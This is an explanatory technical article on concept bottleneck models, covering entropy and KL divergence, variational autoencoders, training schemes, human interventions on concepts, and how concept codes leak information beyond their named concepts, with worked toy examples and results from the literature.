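# Concept bottleneck models and the alignment of latent codes with human concepts

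## Concepts, latent codes and variational autoencoders

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that predicts in two steps. It first estimates properties that people can name, such as "wing colour" or "bone spur", and then computes the final answer from those estimates alone. A user can read the estimates, correct a wrong one and see how the answer changes. Interest in the design has grown quickly. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 works on it, including two from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

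The appeal of a concept bottleneck model depends on whether its units represent the concepts they are named after. A unit named "wing colour" may also encode information about the bird's species, which would mislead anyone who takes the name at face value. Work on this problem draws heavily on research into generative models, which learn to produce data such as images, and especially on the variational autoencoder. It also uses a few quantities from information theory.

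### Codes and concepts

A neural network transforms its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes another, using weights that are adjusted during training. A black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels enters as 4,096 numbers, and a later layer may reduce these to ten. Those ten numbers form a latent code, a vector that serves as the network's internal representation of an input. Each number is one dimension of the code. "Latent" means that the model computes these numbers and they don't appear in the dataset.

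In a toy world of images, every image shows one shape on a black background. The shape is a square or a circle, is red or blue, and sits at one of eight places from left to right, so there are 2 × 2 × 8 = 32 different images. Shape, colour and position are the generative factors of this world, the underlying variables that determine what an input looks like.

A concept is a property of an input that people can name and label. In the toy world the concepts and the generative factors coincide, and researchers who work with computer-drawn images often treat them as the same thing. *Is Disentanglement all you need?* (2021), for example, lists shape, scale, rotation and position as the "concepts" of a set of drawn figures. In photographs, concepts and generative factors differ. Lighting and camera angle affect every pixel of a bird photograph, yet annotators seldom record them. "Striped" is a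 concept, but it doesn't correspond to any single generative factor in the process that produced the zebra.

A concept annotation is a label that gives a concept's value in one training example, such as "colour: red" for an image. Early work on concept bottlenecks assumed that every training example came with a full set of these annotations, but Knab and colleagues point out that this is rarely true in practice.

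A network could encode the 32 toy images in many ways. It could use three numbers, one for each factor, or a single number from 1 to 32 in scrambled order, or three numbers that each mix colour with position. A later layer could recover the whole image from any of these codes, but only the first lets a person read off the colour from one number. Comparing such codes requires a measure of how much information each number contains about each factor.

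### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about a variable before seeing it. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x),$$

and the unit is the bit. Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, derives the formula by counting: among long messages of $N$ independent letters there are roughly $2^{NH}$ typical ones, so reading one yields about $NH$ bits. If half the toy images are red and half blue, colour has an entropy of exactly one bit. If nine in ten are red the entropy drops to 0.47 bits, and if all are red it is zero. Position, with eight equally likely values, has three bits, the most that any eight-valued variable can have.

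Conditional entropy, $H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) - H(Y)$, is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains on average once $Y$ is known. Mutual information is the difference that knowing $Y$ makes:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y).$$

Suppose one number $z$ in a code is 0 for every red image and 1 for every blue one. Knowing $z$ removes the one bit of uncertainty about colour, so $I(z;\text{colour}) = 1$. It leaves the shape as uncertain as before, so $I(z;\text{shape}) = 0$. If $z$ instead gives the wrong colour one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about colour remain and the mutual information falls to 0.53.

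Conditional mutual information asks how much $Y$ adds for an observer who already has a third variable $Z$:

$$I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) - H(X|Y,Z).$$

Conditional mutual information can be larger than plain mutual information. James, Ellison and Crutchfield (2011), in *Anatomy of a Bit*, give the standard one-bit example. Take two independent fair bits and let a third be 1 exactly when they differ. Any two of the three variables share no information, but once the third is known, they share a full bit. In the toy world, let the label be "yes" for red squares and blue circles and "no" for the rest. Neither shape nor colour alone helps predict this label, but given the colour, the shape determines it. Here $I(\text{label};\text{shape}) = 0$ but $I(\text{label};\text{shape}\,|\,\text{colour}) = 1$, so a check that compared shape with the label and ignored colour would miss the dependence.

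Conditioning can also remove shared information. If every square in a biased sample is red and every circle is blue, a perfect colour detector carries one bit of information about shape. Conditional on the true colour, it carries none. Leakage is information in a concept's code beyond what the true concept value carries, so measuring it requires conditional mutual information.

The last tool compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of $P$ from $Q$ is

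$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Witten explains the KL divergence through a test of a theory. If the theory predicts the distribution $Q$ but the true distribution is $P$, then after $N$ observations the probability of what was observed, under the theory, is about $2^{-N D_{KL}}$. The divergence is the rate at which evidence accumulates against $Q$. It is never negative, is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and is asymmetric. If the theory predicts red and blue images equally often and every image is red, the divergence is one bit per image. If the theory predicts only red images and half are blue, the first blue image refutes it and the divergence is infinite. Mutual information is itself a KL divergence, between the true joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ and their joint distribution if they were independent.

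### The autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which maps an image to a low-dimensional code, and a decoder network, which maps the code back to an image. Training adjusts both networks until the output resembles the input. It needs no annotations because the image serves as its own target.

An autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs well from a code that people cannot read. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, cite an analysis by Vincent and colleagues according to which training a plain autoencoder maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between input and code. They add that this criterion is well known to be insufficient for learning useful representations. For example, the scrambled code from 1 to 32 holds all five bits of a toy image, and a flexible enough decoder can reconstruct every picture from it, but neighbouring codes have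 nothing in common and a code of 7.5 decodes to no particular picture.

### The variational autoencoder

The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, assumes that some process generated the data in two steps. The process first draws a code $z$ from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, called the prior, and then draws an image $x$ from a distribution $p_\theta(x|z)$ that depends on the code. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian, whose dimensions are independent and each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A network called the decoder, with weights $\theta$, computes $p_\theta(x|z)$.

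The encoder runs in the opposite direction. Given an image, it outputs a distribution $q_\phi(z|x)$ over the codes that could have produced it, where a plain autoencoder would output a single point. In the common version this is again a Gaussian, so for each dimension $j$ the encoder supplies a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The decoder then receives a random sample from this distribution. Random draws are awkward for training, which works by tracing how a small change in each weight would alter the result, and a bare draw breaks the trace. Kingma and Welling's solution, the reparameterisation trick, is to draw the noise separately and compute

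$$z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\,\epsilon_j, \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The randomness now enters from outside, and $z_j$ is an ordinary function of the encoder's outputs.

Ideally, training would choose the weights that make the observed images as probable as possible under the model. The probability of one image is $p_\theta(x) = \int p(z)\,p_\theta(x|z)\,dz$, a sum over every possible code, and with a neural network as decoder nobody can compute it efficiently. The encoder offers a way round. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, derive it in a few lines. Since $\log p_\theta(x)$ does not depend on $z$, averaging it over samples from the encoder changes nothing. Replace $p_\theta(x)$ by $p_\theta(x,z)/p_\theta(z|x)$, multiply and divide by $q_\phi(z|x)$, and the logarithm splits in two:

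$$\log p_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x,z)}{q_\phi(z|x)}\right] + D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x)\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over codes sampled from the encoder. The second part is a KL divergence and cannot be negative, so the first part can never exceed $\log p_\theta(x)$. Hence its name, the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Raising it improves the generative model and at the same time brings the encoder closer to the true distribution of codes behind each image. Writing $p_\theta(x,z)$ as $p(z)\,p_\theta(x|z)$ gives the form in which most papers state the objective:

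$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction}} \;-\; \underbrace{D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)}_{\text{distance from the prior}}.$$

The reconstruction term is high when the decoder, given a sampled code, assigns high probability to the original image. Maximising it moves the codes of different images apart and reduces the noise around each one, because the decoder will sometimes produce the wrong colour if the codes of a red square and a blue square overlap.

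The KL term pulls the other way, towards a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image. For Gaussians it has an exact formula,

$$D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma_j^2\right),$$

and one can read it as a price list. A dimension with $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$ for every image costs nothing and carries nothing. Suppose a dimension stores colour, with red at $-1$, blue at $+1$ and a standard deviation of 0.3. It costs 1.25 nats per image (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), or 1.8 bits, and delivers very nearly one bit about colour. The rest of the price arises because two narrow clumps of codes do not look like one broad bell curve. In general, the KL term averaged over the data equals the mutual information between image and code plus a second, non-negative divergence, that of the overall distribution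 of codes from the prior. The objective therefore charges for information, and training tends to use a dimension only where the gain in reconstruction covers the charge.

In early experiments, Kingma and Welling trained VAEs with latent codes of various sizes on handwritten digits and face images, and found that superfluous dimensions did not cause overfitting. They attributed this to the regularising effect of the variational bound.

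At the start of training, the decoder is poor and the reconstruction term weak, so the KL term can dominate. The encoder may then settle on the prior for every image and stay there, leaving no information in the code. Kingma and Welling report this problem in their 2019 introduction and describe two remedies. One raises the weight of the KL term slowly from 0 to 1. The other, "free bits", removes any benefit from reducing the information in a group of dimensions below a set threshold; thresholds between 0.125 and 2 nats worked well. They also attribute the blurriness of VAE images to the asymmetry of the KL divergence, which penalizes the model heavily for giving no probability to a real image but only slightly for spreading probability over images that never occur.

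The standard VAE objective has no terms for colour, shape or position. Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Conceptual VAE* that nothing in this objective pushes the model to represent separate concepts in separate dimensions. A code that mixes colour and position across two dimensions can score as well as one that keeps them apart, so a high ELBO does not guarantee disentanglement, the property that each latent dimension responds to at most one generative factor. Their own model replaces the common prior with a learned Gaussian for each label, so that the KL term pulls the colour dimension of a green triangle towards the region for "green".

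### The datasets

Experiments in this field reuse the same few image datasets. Three are built from known generative factors and contain one image for every combination of values. dSprites has 737,280 black-and-white images of a square, an ellipse or a heart, in six sizes, 40 rotations and 32 by 32 positions. Shapes3D, also called 3D Shapes, has 480,000 colour images of an object in a room. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) lists its factors as ten colours each for floor, wall and object, eight sizes, four shapes and 15 viewing angles. MPI3D shows objects attached to a robotic finger. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) lists its seven factors as colour, shape, size, height, background colour and two axes of movement. It has photographed, realistic and toy versions, each with 1,036,800 images according to *DAReN* (2021).

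Because the collection covers every combination of factor values, the factors are independent across it. Any information about shape in a colour code must therefore come from the network. The true value of every factor is also recorded without human annotation.

The other four collections contain handwriting and photographs. MNIST has small greyscale images of handwritten digits, labelled 0 to 9. CelebA has photographs of celebrities' faces, labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling" or "eyeglasses", many of which are correlated. CUB has photographs of 200 bird species, with annotations for details such as bill shape and wing colour. AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) covers 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes, but its annotations describe each kind of animal rather than each photograph, so a zebra is labelled as having hooves even in a photograph where tall grass hides them.

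## How a concept bottleneck ties a layer to named concepts

A concept bottleneck model uses annotations to link each unit of one layer to a named concept, a link that the VAE objective does not make for its latent dimensions. Training penalises differences between each unit's output and what the annotators recorded for its concept.

The idea predates current neural networks. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, wanted to recognise animals that were absent from the training images, using only a description of each animal's attributes. They assembled the original Animals with Attributes dataset, with over 30,000 images, for this task. In the same year Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, tried to determine whether two photographs show the same person.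 They trained 65 classifiers for traits such as "mustache" and "round face", and a final classifier compared the two faces using only those 65 scores. The method cut the best previous error rate on a standard test by about 24%. Networks trained end to end, straight from pixels to answer, soon became more accurate than such systems, and many researchers concluded that working through concepts reduces accuracy.

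### The model and its two losses

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the idea with modern networks. Each training example has an input $x$, a label $y$ and a vector $c$ of $k$ concept annotations. A concept encoder $g$ maps the input to $k$ numbers, $\hat c = g(x)$, and a label predictor $f$ maps those numbers to the prediction $\hat y = f(g(x))$. The label predictor receives nothing else, so $x$ can affect the prediction only through the $k$ numbers.

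Converting an ordinary network takes two changes: resize one layer to $k$ units, and add a loss that compares unit $j$ with annotation $j$. The full training objective is then

$$\min_{f,g}\ \sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\,c_j^{(i)}\big)\Big],$$

where $i$ runs over the training examples. The task loss $L_Y$ measures the error in the final answer, the concept loss $L_C$ measures the error in the concepts, and $\lambda$ sets the weight between them. For graded quantities both losses are squared errors. For a yes-or-no concept the encoder outputs a logit $\ell_j$, which can be any real number, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(\ell)=1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ turns it into a probability. The loss is then the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct value.

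### Three training schemes

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the two networks. Independent training fits the encoder to the annotations and, separately, the label predictor to the true concept values, so the predictor receives the encoder's outputs only at test time. Sequential training fits the encoder first, then fits the label predictor to the encoder's outputs, including their errors. Joint training minimises the whole objective at once, and it is the only method in which errors in the predicted label change the encoder. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, joint training becomes ordinary end-to-end training, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, it approaches sequential training.

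They tested all three on two tasks. The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) dataset supplied 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients, each labeled with a severity grade from 0 to 3. The ten concepts were findings that radiologists use to assign the grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. They dropped eight rarer findings because the networks could not learn them from so few positive examples.

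The other task was to identify the species in CUB's bird photographs. Crowdworkers had labeled the photographs with 312 attributes but often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species share. If most crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow gets that label, even where the photograph hides the wings. In this version of CUB, which many later papers use, all training images of a species have the same concept vector, so the concepts are unusually informative about the species.

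| Training | Severity error, OAI (RMSE) | Species error, CUB | Concept error, OAI (RMSE) | Concept error, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| End to end, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

RMSE is the root mean square error. The concept errors in the last row come from linear probes, simple classifiers fitted afterwards to read concepts out of the finished network. The networks date from 2020, so the absolute figures are now of historical interest, but the comparison between schemes still matters. The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on X-rays, but on birds it raised the error by more than six percentage points under independent or sequential training. Joint training removed most of that increase, which Koh and colleagues attribute to its being free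 to modify the concepts. However, the concept error did not rise, so it does not show what changed in the codes.

On OAI, the sequential bottleneck also matched the end-to-end network with about a quarter of the training data. In a version of CUB with artificial backgrounds, each species appeared against one type of scenery in training and a different type at test. The end-to-end network misidentified 63% of the test birds, while the joint bottleneck misidentified 48%. Many species share each concept, so the concepts weren't tied to a single background in training.

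Koh and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which every relationship is linear, with $d$ input dimensions and noise variances $\sigma_C^2$ in the concepts and $\sigma_Y^2$ in the label. With many training examples, the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck, relative to that of direct prediction, is at most

$$\frac{\tfrac{k}{d}\,\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_C^2}.$$

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and concept noise a tenth as large as label noise, the bound is 0.1. Concepts help most when they are few and annotators can label them more reliably than the final answer.

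### Correcting a concept

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with one that a person supplies. The encoder processes the image once and outputs $\hat c$. The person then changes one entry, such as setting "bone spur" to "absent", and the label predictor runs again on the edited vector. This requires no retraining and leaves the other entries unchanged. The edit changes the model's estimate, so its effect on the prediction doesn't show what causes the disease. In an example from Koh and colleagues, correcting the model's estimate of knee swelling can improve its prediction of arthritis severity even if swelling does not cause arthritis.

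The experiments simulated an expert's corrections by looking up the true annotations. On OAI, the corrections followed a fixed order, starting with the concepts that had helped most on separate validation data. Two corrections reduced the error in the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten concepts corrected, the independently trained model did best, although it had been slightly worse than the others with none corrected. Its label predictor had learned from true concept values, which is what corrections supply, while those of the other two models had learned from the encoder's imperfect estimates.

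In one control, a joint model was trained on OAI with so little weight on the concept loss ($\lambda = 0.01$) that substituting true concept values slightly increased its error. Corrections also helped less when a single linear layer replaced the three-layer network as the label predictor, even though accuracy before intervention was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference. They concluded that task accuracy and concept accuracy together do not determine how well a model will respond to corrections.

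On CUB, the sequential and joint label predictors receive logits, which complicates the procedure. If a person knows that the wing is black, the matching probability is 1, but no finite logit gives a probability of exactly 1. Koh and colleagues therefore set the logit to the 95th percentile of its values on the training images if the concept is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. If a concept's 95th percentile is 2, they set the logit to 2 when the concept is present, which gives a probability of 0.88. The choice of percentile is arbitrary, and Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, dispute its basis in probability theory.

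The simulated expert also corrected related attributes together, so one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour unit. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after the expert had corrected several groups of attributes. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic because they depend on the assumptions that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species have the same attributes.

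The bird groups were chosen at random, which wastes many questions. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites a selection policy that halved the prediction error after 12 corrections on average, compared with 43 for random choice. A common policy is to ask about the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5.

### Probabilities, logits and vectors

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives a general description that covers most variants. The code for each concept is a vector of $m$ numbers, and a scoring function turns it into the probability that the concept is present. Concept accuracy depends only on this probability, but the label predictor receives the code.

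In the simplest case, $m = 1$ and the code is the probability itself, which a person can overwrite directly. A logit is harder to edit but easier to train with. When Koh and colleagues gave the label predictor of their joint bird model probabilities instead of logits, corrections worked better, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that the sigmoid makes optimisation harder by squashing the values. For example, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.998 are nearly equal, but their logits are 3.9 and 6.2. Some models round each concept to 0 or 1, mainly to limit leakage.

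Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, made the code much larger. For every concept $i$, their network computes two vectors from the image: $\mathbf u_i$ for "present" and $\mathbf v_i$ for "absent". A scoring function estimates the probability $\hat p_i$ from both, and the label predictor receives the mixture

$$\mathbf z_i=\hat p_i\,\mathbf u_i+(1-\hat p_i)\,\mathbf v_i.$$

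Suppose the model estimates $\hat p_i = 0.1$ for a concept that a person knows is present. Setting $\hat p_i$ to 1 replaces a mixture of nine-tenths "absent" vector and one-tenth "present" vector with the "present" vector alone. Both vectors depend on the image, so two birds with white wings generally have different codes for "white wings" even after correction.

A label predictor trained only on mixtures may respond poorly to pure vectors. RandInt addresses this by intervening at random during training, replacing each concept's $\hat p_i$ with the true value with probability 0.25. For each replaced concept, the error in the predicted label then adjusts only the vector that matches the true value.

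The larger codes raised accuracy most where the concepts were insufficient for the task. On CelebA, with 6 concepts and 256 classes, the concept embedding model was about 5% more accurate than the same network trained without concepts. A few wrong corrections also harmed it less than they harmed models with one number per concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that even the wrong vector carries information useful for the task. Much of the benefit from corrections came from RandInt. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) trained the model without RandInt, so that no method in their comparison was trained with interventions, and corrections helped it less.

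### Codes that model dependence between concepts

In all of these designs, a correction changes one concept and leaves the rest alone. A person who says that a bird is mainly yellow has also made a yellow crown more likely, but the model ignores this. Vandenhirtz and colleagues' stochastic concept bottleneck model treats the logits as random, with a joint Gaussian distribution

$$\boldsymbol\ell\,|\,x\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu(x),\Sigma(x)\big).$$

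The network outputs the means $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, whose off-diagonal entries express which concepts tend to occur together. The label predictor receives present-or-absent values sampled from this distribution. When a correction sets the logit of concept $a$ to $\ell_a'$, the mean of every other logit $b$ shifts by the standard rule for Gaussians:

$$\mu_b' = \mu_b+\frac{\Sigma_{ba}}{\Sigma_{aa}}\,(\ell_a'-\mu_a).$$

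Suppose "mainly yellow" and "yellow crown" have mean logits of $-1$ and $-0.5$, each with a variance of 4, and their covariance is 3. Raising the first logit to 2 raises the second's mean by $\tfrac34\times 3 = 2.25$, to 1.75. The probability of a yellow crown, computed at the mean logit, rises from 0.38 to 0.85 without a separate question about the crown.

The percentile rule can move a logit in the wrong direction. If the model gives "mainly yellow" a logit of 3 and the 95th percentile is 2, confirming the colour lowers that logit, and the logit for "yellow crown" falls too. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead search a 99% confidence region around the prediction for the logit that best fits the person's answer, and only allow changes in the direction of that answer. Before any corrections, their model was about as accurate as the others they tested, with 69.9% on CUB against 67.7% for a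 standard bottleneck with binary concepts. After a few corrections, it was clearly more accurate. An earlier design also captures dependence between concepts by predicting them one at a time, each conditioned on those before it, but it took 15 times as long to run on the test images.

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, objects that the Gaussian version updates the other concepts from a logit found by optimisation and not from the person's answer itself. Park's model, published in November 2026, replaces the Gaussian with a set of $K$ latent classes, each a typical combination of concepts. The network estimates the probability $\pi_k(x)$ that the image belongs to class $k$, and the probability $p_{kj}(x)$ of concept $j$ within that class. Inside a class the concepts are independent. Dependence arises because the class is unknown, and a correction changes only the class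 weights, by Bayes' rule:

$$\pi_k' \propto \pi_k(x)\,p_{kj}(x)\quad\text{if the person says that concept } j \text{ is present.}$$

Park illustrates the idea with earrings and necklaces, which go together because both suit a dressed-up appearance. If "dressed-up" and "casual" are equally likely, and each item has a probability of 0.8 in the dressed-up class and 0.2 in the casual class, the probability of a necklace starts at 0.5. Once a person confirms earrings, the class weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and the probability of a necklace rises to $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$. The update is exact and needs no search or sampling. Park also trains the label predictor partly on true concept values, because those are its inputs once a person has corrected every concept.

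On CUB, five corrections brought Park's model to 96.9% accuracy, against 87.5% for the stochastic bottleneck and 76.8% for a standard bottleneck with binary concepts. The gain was probably this large partly because CUB has one concept vector per species, so a few true values quickly narrow down the candidates, and a model that has learned the common combinations can fill in the rest. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs whose concept labels came from another AI model. There the stochastic bottleneck lost accuracy after the first few corrections, while Park's model improved steadily. Adding latent classes to a concept embedding model, which uses vector codes, raised its accuracy on CUB from 87.5% to 99.3%, averaged over all stages of correction.

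### Incomplete concept sets

Better handling of corrections can't supply a concept that nobody annotated. A concept set is complete if, once the true concepts are known, the image has nothing more to add about the label. In the notation of conditional mutual information, with $C$ for the whole set of concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga writes this as

$$I(Y;X\,|\,C)\approx 0.$$

A concept set is incomplete when this quantity is clearly above zero. Suppose the label in the toy world is "yes" for red squares in the left half of the image, and annotators recorded shape and colour but not position. For three quarters of the images, these concepts determine that the label is "no". For the other quarter, the red squares, they leave one bit of uncertainty about the label. Hence $I(Y;X\,|\,C) = 0.25$ bits, and no label predictor that uses only the true shape and colour can recover this information. Espinosa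 Zarlenga gives the example of a set of animal concepts that omits "scales", which a model needs to recognise reptiles.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are normally incomplete outside benchmarks. Annotation is expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. Language models can propose concepts automatically, but bottlenecks built on those concepts still tend to perform worse than unrestricted networks, which suggests that these sets are incomplete too. CUB and AwA2 assign concept labels to whole classes, so their full concept sets determine the class, and researchers have to remove concepts to study incompleteness. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, cuts CUB from 112 concepts to 22 and AwA2 from 85 to 9.

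When Espinosa Zarlenga removed concepts from CUB, accuracy fell more for independently trained bottlenecks than for designs that do less to keep label information out of the concept codes. If a pure bottleneck keeps its accuracy after losing concepts, the missing information must be passing through the remaining concept codes, because there is no other route.

### What the concept loss leaves open

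Almudévar and colleagues show that minimising the concept loss amounts to maximising $I(Z_j;C_j)$, the information that code $Z_j$ carries about its own concept $C_j$. The loss therefore requires each code to contain its concept but allows it to contain other information too. They point out that, in the worst case, a single code could hold the entire input and still satisfy the loss.

A single logit can predict its concept correctly and still carry other information. Suppose the toy world's colour logit is positive for red and negative for blue, and its magnitude runs from 10 to 17, with one value for each of the shape's eight possible positions. Every value gives the correct colour a probability above 0.9999, so the concept loss is almost zero and concept accuracy is perfect, even though the logit also encodes three bits about position.

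Trained models do store extra information in their codes. In the concept embedding model, the nearest neighbours of a bird's code for "white wings" tended to be birds of the same species, not just other birds with white wings. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of bottleneck and found that high concept and task accuracy can coexist with leakage. Joint training favours this leakage when the concept set is incomplete. In the task about red squares on the left, a colour code that also holds position supplies the missing quarter of a bit, which lowers the task loss and leaves the concept loss almost unchanged.

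## Leakage: what a concept code carries besides its concept

Researchers measure leakage in a concept code against what the true concept would carry. Espinosa Zarlenga, drawing on work by Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), distinguishes two forms. Write $C_i$ for the true value of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ for its code and $Y$ for the label. Inter-concept leakage means that the code carries more information about some other concept $j$ than the true concept does:

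$$I(\hat C_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j).$$

Task leakage means that the code carries more information about the label than the true concept does:

$$I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y).$$

The right-hand sides matter because true concepts are often correlated. Most birds with a yellow crown have other yellow parts, so even a perfect code for "yellow crown" carries information about "yellow breast". Leakage is only the information beyond what this natural correlation explains.

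Concept error differs from leakage in that the code has too little information about its own concept, rather than too much about something else. A colour code that gives the wrong colour at random for one image in ten is inaccurate but leaks nothing, because random mistakes carry no information, while a code that makes no mistakes can still leak.

### One leaked bit at perfect accuracy

Let a concept $c$ and an unannotated factor $u$ be independent fair bits, and let the label equal $u$. The concept is then useless for the task. Suppose that joint training produces this code:

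| Concept $c$ | Factor $u$ | Code | Code after rounding | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.19 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |

The code always gives the right concept value when read as a probability with a cut-off at 0.5. But the higher value in each pair marks $u = 1$, so the code also determines the label. The task leakage is one bit, since $I(C;Y) = 0$ and $I(\hat C;Y) = 1$. A label predictor with a single threshold can get three of the four rows right, and a small neural network can get all four.

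Rounding the code erases the leaked bit, and so does an intervention. If a person confirms that the concept is present, the code becomes 1, whatever $u$ is. The label predictor never received exactly 0 or 1 in training. If it treats them like the nearest training codes, 0.01 and 0.99, its output equals $c$, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50% even though the predicted concept was already correct.

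Joint training would favor such a code because the code can lower the total loss. Compared with a code that stays at 0.01 and 0.99, it raises the average concept loss by 0.10 nats and lowers the task loss by 0.69, so the total falls for any concept weight $\lambda$ below about 6.9. A larger $\lambda$ does not rule out leakage, because narrower gaps add less concept loss. With pairs such as 0.01 and 0.02, the total still falls for $\lambda$ up to about 137.

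*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes the same kind of leakage with two codes. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so these concepts cannot separate them. But a jointly trained encoder can give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats and the reverse for dogs, so the label predictor only has to compare the two numbers. A test that examines one code at a time could miss this.

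Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, therefore take all the codes together and condition on all the true concepts. Their definition of leakage is

$$I(Y;\hat C\,|\,C) = H(Y|C) - H(Y|\hat C,C).$$

For a single code that never gets its concept wrong, the conditional measure equals the difference $I(\hat C;Y) - I(C;Y)$, and both are one bit in the table. They can disagree when the code makes mistakes. Suppose the toy world's label is whether the shape is in the leftmost of the eight places, and a colour code gives the wrong colour exactly when it is. By itself the code carries no information about the label, so the difference is zero. Someone who also knows the true colour can spot the mistakes and read off the label, so the conditional measure is 0.54 bits. A label predictor can exploit this pattern only if another code reveals the true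 colour.

### A bottleneck with one concept

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by narrowing the bottleneck to a single unit. For each of the ten concepts, they trained models to grade the knee X-rays of the OAI dataset using only that concept. They compared these models with a "concept oracle", a label predictor that receives that concept's true value.

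With only one concept, the oracle's error in the severity grade ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained model's error ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, hardly worse than its 0.42 with all ten concepts. With the tenth concept alone, its error was 0.44, compared with 0.80 for the oracle. A unit that held only that finding could not support such accurate grades, so the model's unit must have carried other information about severity.

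Models trained sequentially or independently came much closer to the oracle, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that these schemes do not reward the encoder for including the label. However, the sequential model's error was lower than the oracle's for nine of the ten concepts and equal for the tenth. The gaps were at most 0.09, but they suggest that some leakage occurs even when the encoder is trained without the label.

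Margeloiu and colleagues also computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. On CUB, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened in both joint and independent models, so the task loss cannot be the only cause. A majority vote gives every bird of a species the same concept values. This probably contributes, since an encoder can recognise the species from the whole bird and infer its leg colour. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a later study in which Raman and colleagues masked the part of the image that shows a concept, and the models still predicted a value for that concept.

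The saliency maps are weaker evidence of leakage than the one-concept test because they indicate where a code's information comes from, not how much it carries beyond its concept. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that existing saliency methods may be ill suited to concept bottlenecks.

### Codes for 4 and 5 that separate odd from even

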